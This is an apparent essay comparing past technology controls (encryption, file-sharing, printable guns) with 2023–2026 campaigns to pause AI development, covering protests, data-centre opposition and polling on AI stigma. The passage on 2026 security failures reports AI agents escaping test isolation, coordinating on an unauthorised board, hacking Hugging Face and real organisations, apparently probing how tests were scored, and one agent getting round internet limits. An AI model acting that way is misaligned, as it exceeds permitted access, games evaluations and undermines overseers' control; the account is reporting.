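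Key escrow would have worked only if other governments had adopted it too. A German company, for example, had little reason to buy a product whose keys the US government held. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, draws on interviews with eleven people involved, including officials, executives and campaigners, and concludes that key escrow failed because industry feared losing foreign customers. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House committee on encryption, said the policy papers he sent to the president never mentioned the court cases as relevant. Several interviewees thought PGP had little influence because it was too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's top lawyer, said the agency would gladly have let hobbyists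 write encryption software if no company making more than $10 million a year ever tried to. Another NSA official, however, thought the court rulings were the main cause.

The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and some had reputations to protect. Baker also complained that nobody had looked closely at industry's claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products. But the companies didn't need to prove it, because Congress found their argument plausible. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives was sponsoring a bill to relax the export rules.

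The administration gave way that September. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to non-government customers. According to the bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products before sale, and sales to foreign governments and armies could need a licence.

The controls did delay strong encryption somewhat. For most of the 1990s, much of the software that people bought had encryption the NSA could break, even though PGP was free. But the controls also had an unexpected effect on later security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which engineers had left in the software, and then steal passwords.

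### Napster and its successors

In June 1999 a student named Shawn Fanning released Napster, a program for sharing songs. Users kept the files on their own computers, while Napster's servers held an index of who had which song. Tens of millions of people signed up. Record companies sued in December 1999. Because the service depended on the index, a court order against one company was enough to shut it down in July 2001.

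Napster's users moved to programs such as Kazaa and Grokster, which had no central index. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that companies could be liable for encouraging their users to infringe copyright. Grokster closed, and a court shut down LimeWire, another popular service, in 2010. Each closure removed an easy way to find songs but left the copies on people's computers.

The record companies also sued their own customers. They began in September 2003 with 261 people, including a 12-year-old girl in New York whose mother settled for $2,000. By 2008, when they stopped filing such suits in large numbers, they had pursued about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota refused to settle, and after three trials and an appeal she owed $222,000 for sharing 24 songs.

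American recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to under $7 billion in 2014. Most economists who have studied the decline blame copying for much of it, though people had also finished replacing their old records with CDs and could now buy one song instead of an album. Revenue recovered to $17.7 billion in 2024, mostly from streaming, but that is about a third below the peak after adjusting for inflation.

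### Enforcement or convenience

The lawsuits against users frightened people, at least for a while. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of that year, though some people may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. By early 2005 the share was back up to 22%, which included people using new legal shops. In Sweden, a 2009 law made it easier to identify people who shared files. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated that the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. The effect then faded, possibly because so few cases reached court.

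Legal music services lasted better. Apple opened its iTunes shop in 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents. Spotify, launched in Sweden in 2008, let people play almost any song immediately, either free with advertisements or for a monthly fee. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that in the mid-2010s Spotify reduced both piracy and paid downloads, leaving the industry's revenue roughly unchanged. Revenue grew later, as many more people subscribed.

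Suing the file-sharing services probably helped legal streaming to succeed. Convenience alone does not explain its success, because Napster had been convenient too. Without the court orders against Napster and LimeWire, Spotify would have had to compete with free services that were just as easy to use, and would have had less reason to pay the record companies for licences. The case that suing users helped is much weaker.

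Copying never became shameful to most of the people who did it. In 2003, 67% of Americans who downloaded music told Pew that they didn't care whether it was under copyright. Film studios ran advertisements comparing piracy to stealing a car, and people mocked the advertisements. Someone who copies a song doesn't take it away from its owner, and the most visible victims were large companies suing children. Keck and Sikkink's account of which norms spread implies that a norm against copying would fail, since copying caused nobody bodily harm. In 2023 the music industry's international survey found that 29% of people still got music from unlicensed sources. Most people who stopped copying had found subscriptions easier, and they might start again if subscriptions became too expensive.

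### A pistol to download

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the design for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told him to take it down, citing the arms export rules it had once applied to encryption. He complied, but people had already downloaded the design about 100,000 times. Copies soon appeared on The Pirate Bay, a site best known for pirated music and films.

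Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, sued in 2015. Like Bernstein, it argued that the files were speech. It lost the early rulings, but in 2018 the Trump administration settled, agreed to let the company publish and paid almost $40,000 of its legal costs. A group of states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the end of July, several days after Wilson had put the files back online. He responded by selling copies by post to American customers.

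In 2020 the government moved most of these files from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, as it had done with encryption in 1996. This time the Commerce Department kept a rule requiring a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. The rule may deter identifiable companies, but it does little to stop anonymous users who already have the files from sharing them.

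Kits turned out to be the more serious problem for the police. American law requires licensed dealers to check buyers' backgrounds and makers to put serial numbers on guns. Companies sold kits of unfinished parts without doing either, arguing that the parts were not yet a gun. Police sent about 1,600 guns without serial numbers for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency ruled that many kits count as guns, so their sellers need licences and must check customers' backgrounds.

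Kit makers and gun owners challenged the rule, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The decision was fairly narrow. It held that the gun law of 1968 covers at least some kits, so makers can still dispute particular products and a later government can still repeal the rule. Several large cities recovered fewer untraceable guns after 2022, but some had also sued the biggest kit maker, Polymer80, which closed in 2024, so the decline can't be attributed to the rule alone.

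The kit rule does not depend on finding files, because a kit is an object that somebody has to sell and deliver. It does not affect people who print the parts themselves. The pistol that police found on the man accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare in December 2024 appeared to be partly printed.

### What governments control instead

Once a file is public, removing one copy leaves all the others. The restrictions that lasted were therefore on things harder to copy than a file. For music, these were the services most people use to listen, and for guns, they were the kits and their sellers. Some politicians now want to restrict 3D printers as well. In January 2026 New York's governor proposed requiring printers sold in the state to block the printing of guns. That would be difficult, because the software would have to recognise gun parts by their shape and owners may be able to replace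 it.

After losing the public argument over encryption, the American government turned to the companies that handle people's messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described efforts to plant weaknesses in commercial encryption and a programme called PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from Google, Apple and other firms. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in such methods because it had lost the debate of the 1990s. Companies have since become less willing to help. In 2016 Apple fought an order to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, and in February 2025 it withdrew its most secure form of online storage from British customers after the government reportedly demanded access.

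Governments can also punish conduct, including possession. In 2015, New South Wales, Australia, made it a crime to possess designs for printable guns without a licence. Police can rarely see what is on someone's computer, so such a law mainly helps them charge people whose homes they are already searching.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI shares some of the features that defeated the encryption controls. Companies want to sell it around the world, and foreign rivals are ready to supply any customers they lose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) points out that AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that the same systems and knowledge have both civilian and military uses. American officials had classified encryption as dual-use too.

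But people could use PGP, shared songs and gun designs with ordinary equipment. A home computer in 1991 could run the best encryption available to the public, and in 2013 anyone could buy a 3D printer suitable for making the gun. The largest AI models need far more powerful machines even to run, although smaller open-weight models work on a good home computer.

The files also didn't need expensive replacements. A song copied from Napster in 2000 sounds the same today, and one programmer who had fallen behind on his mortgage wrote PGP. A copied AI model keeps working too, but newer models soon surpass it, and few organisations can afford to train a better one. Record companies had to worry about every song already on people's computers, but a campaign against AI development could succeed without removing existing models if it stopped the next training run.

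## The campaign to stop AI development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI company to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. According to Morgan (2026), who spent time with San Francisco's activists for the magazine UnHerd, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk. The number of signatories eventually passed 30,000.

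No company paused development. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might not have set it back much, but he did not agree to one. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies continued to develop AI.

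### What each group wants

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht that May and named it after the letter. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI wants a worldwide pause in frontier development until people know how to build powerful AI safely, and it requires its members to obey the law. A separate organisation, PauseAI US, demonstrates and lobbies in Washington under Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist.

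Elmore says she threw out two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to use civil disobedience. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. In September 2025 Reichstadter, who had left the group by then, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the company did not respond. Stop AI's demand is closer to a taboo than any other group's, because a permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it.

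ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, focuses on politicians. Its staff brief lawmakers on the risk of human extinction from AI and ask them to support a ban on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, gathered more than 100,000 signatures within a few months. Early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. These conditions are easy to agree with partly because they are vague. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached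 a consensus, so an ambitious researcher could claim that they have, much as He Jiankui claimed to have met similar conditions on editing human embryos.

Several signatories also argue that a prohibition would mean giving up very little. In the announcement by Hardin, the actor Stephen Fry says there is "simply no need" for superintelligence to get the most out of AI, and others say that specialised tools could cure diseases without it. If they are right, the sacrifice is small, as it was for the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria, but the AI companies are spending as though they believe it would be large.

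Stop the AI Race, which Michaël Trazzi started in 2026, first asked the head of every major AI laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly did the same. According to Financial Express, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had answered "I think so" in January when an interviewer asked about a collective pause. Such a promise commits a laboratory to little, since a single company that refuses, perhaps in China, releases all the others. But executives often say they would stop if their rivals did, and the demand gives them a chance to put that on record. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* ("Protesters ask Trump and Xi for a treaty to curb the race") reports that by November the group was asking Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence.

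Pull the Plug, the newest British group, began in the winter of 2025–26. Its founders are Frieda Lurken, who also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Its main demand, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, is for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. It doesn't demand a halt, and an assembly could still allow companies to train larger models. The group complains about harms people can already see, such as copyright theft, misinformation and surveillance.

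### Security failures and the companies' pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Campaigners would call this a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that changes how people see a technology.

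OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said that, until it had better safeguards, it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any testing or running of them that involved tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a few days later that OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October.

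These are the first real pauses in frontier development, and three years of campaigning probably had little to do with them. Each came within weeks of a specific failure. Both companies said they would resume once they had fixed their security, and neither suggested that the work itself was wrong. Several hundred people happened to be protesting outside OpenAI's headquarters on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face began, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The campaign may have made the companies more willing to announce their pauses, or made the pauses last longer, but there is no direct evidence of either.

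The pauses weaken the common argument, made by both executives and protesters, that no company can risk stopping alone. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, though nobody has shown that a company could do this for years.

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". AI researchers had resigned with warnings before. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left, he wrote to his colleagues that "the world is in peril", though he meant several other crises as well as AI. Coxon's warning got much more attention, probably because it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

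Employees who stayed in the industry signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match that commitment and Musk wrote "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

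In his proposal, Amodei concedes more than the companies had before by accepting that they should not advance as fast as they can. The proposal is still far from what PauseAI wants. He asks for a slower, better-supervised race, which would also suit companies that are already ahead, and he doesn't treat building frontier models as shameful.

### Recruits and marches

The incidents brought the campaign new supporters. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to an article republished by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine news site. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that "tens of thousands" of people signed up to the British campaign at about the same time. That figure can't be a count of volunteers, and may include people who only joined a mailing list or signed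 a petition. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said that handing out leaflets in Brixton, in south London, had never been so easy. Many of the people he met there were worried about schoolchildren's thinking skills or sloppy work at the office, and those who talked about AI killing everyone were mostly young.

The crowds have also grown. Two people came to PauseAI's first British protest in 2023, and a few dozen came to a protest in the summer of 2025. But recruits do not always turn up. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports only about two dozen protesters on 17 September, soon after Coxon's warning, at a technology conference where Altman and Amodei were speaking. The protest was on a Thursday morning, which probably reduced turnout.

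| Date in 2026 | Place and organiser | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| March | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200, by Trazzi's count | Financial Express |
| 11 July | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Over 200 | Hindustan Times |
| 11 July, another estimate | The same march | About 400 | Financial Express |
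| 17 September | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 14 November | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | About 150 | Enikos |
| 21 November | London, PauseAI UK | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

Pull the Plug put the February total at 500, counting everyone who came during the day, including to the discussion afterwards. The November protest in San Francisco was one of about twenty around the world, and about 100 people attended the one in Paris. Pull the Plug plans another London march for 5 December. Even the largest of these crowds was far smaller than the million people who gathered in New York in 1982 to support nuclear disarmament, or the 65,000 who marched in Washington after the accident at Three Mile Island.

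The marchers also disagree about what is wrong with AI. In February, PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while an illustrator carried a flag that called AI "the thief of everything" and others complained about the water that data centres use. Lurken told Transformer that the movement did not have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious future ones. That is a sensible way to attract marchers, but it could weaken the movement in negotiations, because a government could pay artists and reduce data centres' water use while letting AI training continue. Not all the marchers shun the technology. In November, Zack M. Davis, who wants a treaty to stop the race, called today's AI extraordinary and carried a placard he had made with it.

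### Disruption and violence

In early autumn 2026, four members of Pull the Plug disrupted a dinner at a London hotel where an executive of the chip company Nvidia was speaking. One filmed while the others unfurled a banner and shouted until they were wrestled out. The previous month, another member had given a speech from a chair at an AI conference, and the video got 153,000 likes on Instagram. In San Francisco, Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI went to jail in August for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. She is believed to be the first person jailed for direct action against AI.

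Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's international organisation, thinks direct action like that of climate activists who glued themselves to roads is "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke "an immune response" and let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. Pull the Plug, which has some members from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, hopes instead to make executives uncomfortable and show frightened people that they can do something.

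Research on climate protest partly supports both sides. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. So PauseAI might gain from tactics it condemns if the public can tell it apart from Pull the Plug, which may be difficult when the two groups march together.

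All the groups condemn violence, but some of it has come from people close to them. In November 2025 Kirchner, the co-founder of Stop AI, allegedly hit another of its leaders, Matthew Hall, after being refused access to the group's money. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner then disappeared, callers warned the police he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. The group, which once carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", had already begun to tone down its message. Hall believes people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

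In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. The accused, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence and that he was never a member. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. The same month, someone opposed to data centres fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician.

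Nobody seems to have published a survey measuring support for these groups before and after the attacks. The visible harms were smaller. Elmore, in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, also had to answer questions about the attack. Some members of Stop AI worried that people would associate them with it. PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply a few months later, so the violence evidently did not ruin the campaign, though the campaign might have grown faster without it. The historical evidence is more discouraging. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) estimated that violent protests in American cities in 1968 probably decided that year's presidential election by moving white voters towards the Republicans.

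The campaign's critics say its message encourages such attacks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if young, anxious people turn to extreme action after hearing that extinction is imminent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence, thinks it is wrong to blame the groups' existence and that ignoring their concerns makes violence more likely. Both could be right. A campaigner who sincerely expects extinction can hardly avoid saying so, and most people who hear it will never hurt anyone.

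### Local opposition to data centres

The people who have done most to obstruct the AI industry are residents near proposed data centres. They object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills, and rarely talk about extinction. But companies train and run their models in data centres, so these residents are obstructing physical infrastructure that AI depends on. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports 843 opposition groups, in every American state except Hawaii. One weekend in July, residents held 142 protests in 42 states. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, a century-old countryside charity's supporter list has grown from 400 names to 4,000.

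Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch counted 45, worth $68 billion, in the next three months. Relae, another firm that tracks such projects, found that communities stopped 16 data centres outright between July and September, up from seven in the same months of 2025 (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five.

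The dollar figures are less reliable than the project counts. Relae values the 16 cancellations it counted at $64 billion, while Heatmap Pro, a data service, puts cancelled investment in the same three months at about $130 billion and the total for 2026 at $260 billion or more. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so any total rests on incomplete data. Heatmap estimates that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled.

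It is unclear how much this has reduced the industry's computing power. The largest technology companies still expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, and a developer who is refused in one county can apply in the next. That is becoming harder because some towns and states now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). New York has a statewide moratorium on large new data centres, Texas also has a moratorium, and Maine fell one House vote short of passing a ban. Opponents of American nuclear power also won plant by plant, through hearings and delays that made reactors too expensive. But utilities had to build near their customers, while an AI company can train a model on another continent.

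Few of these objections are moral objections to AI. Virginia answered one of them by making the companies pay for the power lines that only they need, which may have satisfied residents who wanted lower bills. Someone can oppose a data centre and still use ChatGPT without being inconsistent. Still, data centres give the wider campaign what Fournes calls a "very physical, concrete object of protest", and the cancellations are the clearest case of protest stopping something the AI industry wanted. Trump has said that the communities refusing data centres want to be "backwards and poor".

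### How governments answered

After the London march in February, PauseAI (2026) complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had not even opened a consultation on a law. In Washington, the main response to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, and Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". It resembles a weak version of Amodei's first proposal and contains nothing that PauseAI or Stop the AI Race had asked for.

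Trump and Xi had met in Washington a few days earlier and agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, five days after the protesters in San Francisco asked them for a treaty. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that both leaders agreed "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. He did not expect this to affect their competition for supremacy in AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

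The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement but doesn't explain what the guardrails are. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua described an agreement that definite.

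Even by Bessent's account, the two leaders agreed only on a rule about the use of AI in war. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower rule in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits what AI systems a company may train. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they are meant to keep American developers ahead.

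Trump made his opposition to a treaty plain on the day he met Xi. He told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's new name for AI in general. The signatories of October 2025 had chosen the word to mean a machine that nobody had built and that most people could agree not to build. When the American president uses it for products that millions of people already like, a call to prohibit superintelligence is much easier to mistake for a call to prohibit all AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

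## Whether stigma could deprive AI developers of staff, money and customers

Donald Trump has rejected any agreement to stop AI development, but the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks ordinary people's disapproval could slow it without one. He argued this in a May 2023 essay for a competition about how soon somebody would develop AGI, or roughly human-level AI. Miller complained that most forecasts assume AI developers will keep getting more staff and money. He thought there was a fairly high chance that a moral backlash would cut off much of both before 2043.

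### How the backlash is supposed to work

Miller predicts a backlash that starts with harms from ordinary AI rather than superintelligence. In his scenario, lawyers, accountants and programmers lose their jobs, and they have the education and free time to organise. Companies sell sexual chatbots that imitate people's neighbours or former partners, and terrorists and stalkers use AI to find and kill their victims. Films have taught the public for generations to fear thinking machines, so people only have to connect that fear to real events.

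In Miller's account, people then come to see AI as evil rather than as a flawed product. He argues that moral disgust spreads from the technology to the people who build it, and then to anyone who deals with them. Parents would disown children who work in AI, and landlords would refuse to rent to them. He expects AI researchers to cope badly because they are used to being admired, and he thinks many could move to well-paid jobs in cybersecurity or video games.

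Investors who avoid tobacco and weapons would also start avoiding AI. Shareholders might sell Microsoft or Google stock because the stigma attached to a small AI laboratory had damaged the whole company's reputation. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal advice would turn AI developers away to protect their own reputations. Miller puts laws near the end of this sequence because he thinks governments can agree to ban something only once the public considers it wrong. Citizens who thought AGI development was evil would also report it, which would make a ban easier to enforce.

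In the essay, Miller took no position on whether this would be a good thing. He has since called for people to stigmatise AGI developers nonviolently, by describing them as reckless and evil. He says this could work much faster than waiting for elections and treaties.

### Profits, pornography and the wrong target

Critics who debated the essay with Miller doubted that disapproval could ever be strong enough. One argued that it would have to be about as universal as the stigma against incest. Cryptocurrency and gene editing have both provoked outrage, but large communities still support and work on them. Pornography is an even better example, because it remains a big, profitable industry with plenty of capable staff even though many people look down on it.

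Miller replied that anyone can make pornography with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, whereas an AI developer needs large investments, skilled recruits and rented computers. This is a good reply, because people who disapprove of AI development could withhold any of these. But it doesn't account for government support. Cybercrime also takes skill and carries more stigma than pornography, yet it flourishes in countries whose governments tolerate or support it. A government that thought AGI was vital to its security could similarly protect and pay its developers.

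The critics also pointed to the enormous profits that AGI might bring. Miller considers these speculative and says a public that despised AI would not believe in them. He compares AI with behaviour genetics and intelligence research, which in his view offered great benefits until political hostility crushed them. The comparison partly undermines his argument, because hostility has not stopped behaviour genetics, whose researchers now analyse the DNA of millions of people. Miller also observes that the researchers who stayed in such fields tend not to mind being disliked. If stigma had the same effect in AI, the most conscientious engineers might leave first, and the work would pass to people with fewer scruples.

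Another objection is that public anger may lead to measures that don't restrict AI development. Someone who loses a job or finds a fake nude of herself online has good reason to be furious, but a government could respond with unemployment benefits and a law against fake nudes. Neither would stop a company from training a larger model. One reader agreed with Miller that moral concerns already slow AI a little, but predicted that no backlash would produce measures drastic and well targeted enough to matter.

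### Whom to shun

People who agree that building AGI is wrong still disagree about who deserves the blame. Miller has called for stigmatising everyone associated with AGI development. A participant in one debate, who also wants AGI developers to suffer social consequences, objected that "associated" is too broad because it could include people trying to stop AGI and perhaps engineers who work on self-driving cars. He would shun only those responsible for frontier development. Miller largely accepted this and said he had no problem with narrow AI such as self-driving cars or better matchmaking apps.

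The narrower target is fairer and probably more effective, because researchers are more likely to leave frontier development if they have a respectable job to go to. But it is hard to apply. Google trains frontier models and also runs the email service that many protesters use. A safety researcher at Anthropic may make its models less dangerous while helping the company sell them. Miller's contagion argument implies that the public would not make such distinctions anyway.

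Another critic preferred a boycott, arguing that AI developers mostly socialise with each other and would hardly notice if strangers shunned them. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would not give up Gmail or Windows. Both objections seem right, which weakens the case for either method.

### How many people object on principle

Miller was guessing how people would feel, but psychologists have since measured this, at least for the use of AI. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues first analysed the moral language in nearly 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Such language was about as common in headlines on AI as in those on vaccines and GM organisms. Its use in AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But journalists choose headlines to attract attention, so headlines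 are only a rough guide to what readers believe.

The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would stay opposed even if the AI proved safe and beneficial. Most also said it was wrong no matter how much it was used or what the local customs were. Since opponents were a minority for every use, people who objected on principle were an even smaller minority. Michael Inzlicht, another of the researchers, describes the people who moralise AI as a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

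An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses of AI and found that most opponents of three of them (AI art, AI companions and legal AI) disregarded risks and benefits. The fourth was apparently chatbots. If so, this kind of principled objection was least common among opponents of the product that frontier developers mainly sell.

People who disliked one use of AI tended to dislike the others, and a statistical model with a single general attitude to AI fitted the answers best. This supports Miller's idea that disgust spreads. Inzlicht takes these findings to mean that opponents feel first and find reasons afterwards, because they usually gave practical reasons even when they had said that practical results would not change their minds. That may be true of many opponents, but some may not have believed the researchers' assumption that AI could be safe.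 An artist who objects that a company copied her work without permission also has a reason unrelated to practical results.

The strongest evidence that these attitudes matter comes from a later experiment. Researchers invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, for what *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes as a grading task, in which using AI would have benefited them. An earlier moralisation score one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than five in six people) went with 42% less use of AI. So some people act on their objections, but the task measured only whether they would use AI themselves. Someone who refuses to use it may have no opinion on whether a company should train a bigger model.

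*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered far more uses. A sample of 589 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, rated 100 ways of using or treating AI, 12 per participant, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant had the highest, 6.01. Participants also said whether each action was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it made people less accountable. These five judgements accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 70%, so people were also judging AI by standards that a safety test would not cover.

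These results suggest that most people don't condemn AI as a whole, but find some uses repellent and others acceptable. People also tended to be more accepting of the uses they had tried, and the most widely used applications were usually the most accepted. This doesn't prove that familiarity reduces objections, because people who already approve of something are more likely to try it. But if familiarity does reduce objections, a movement to make AI taboo has limited time, because more people start using AI every month.

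### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Polls about AI in general show more hostility. The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both parties' supporters chose "too quickly", but the share was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%).

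At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would have little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

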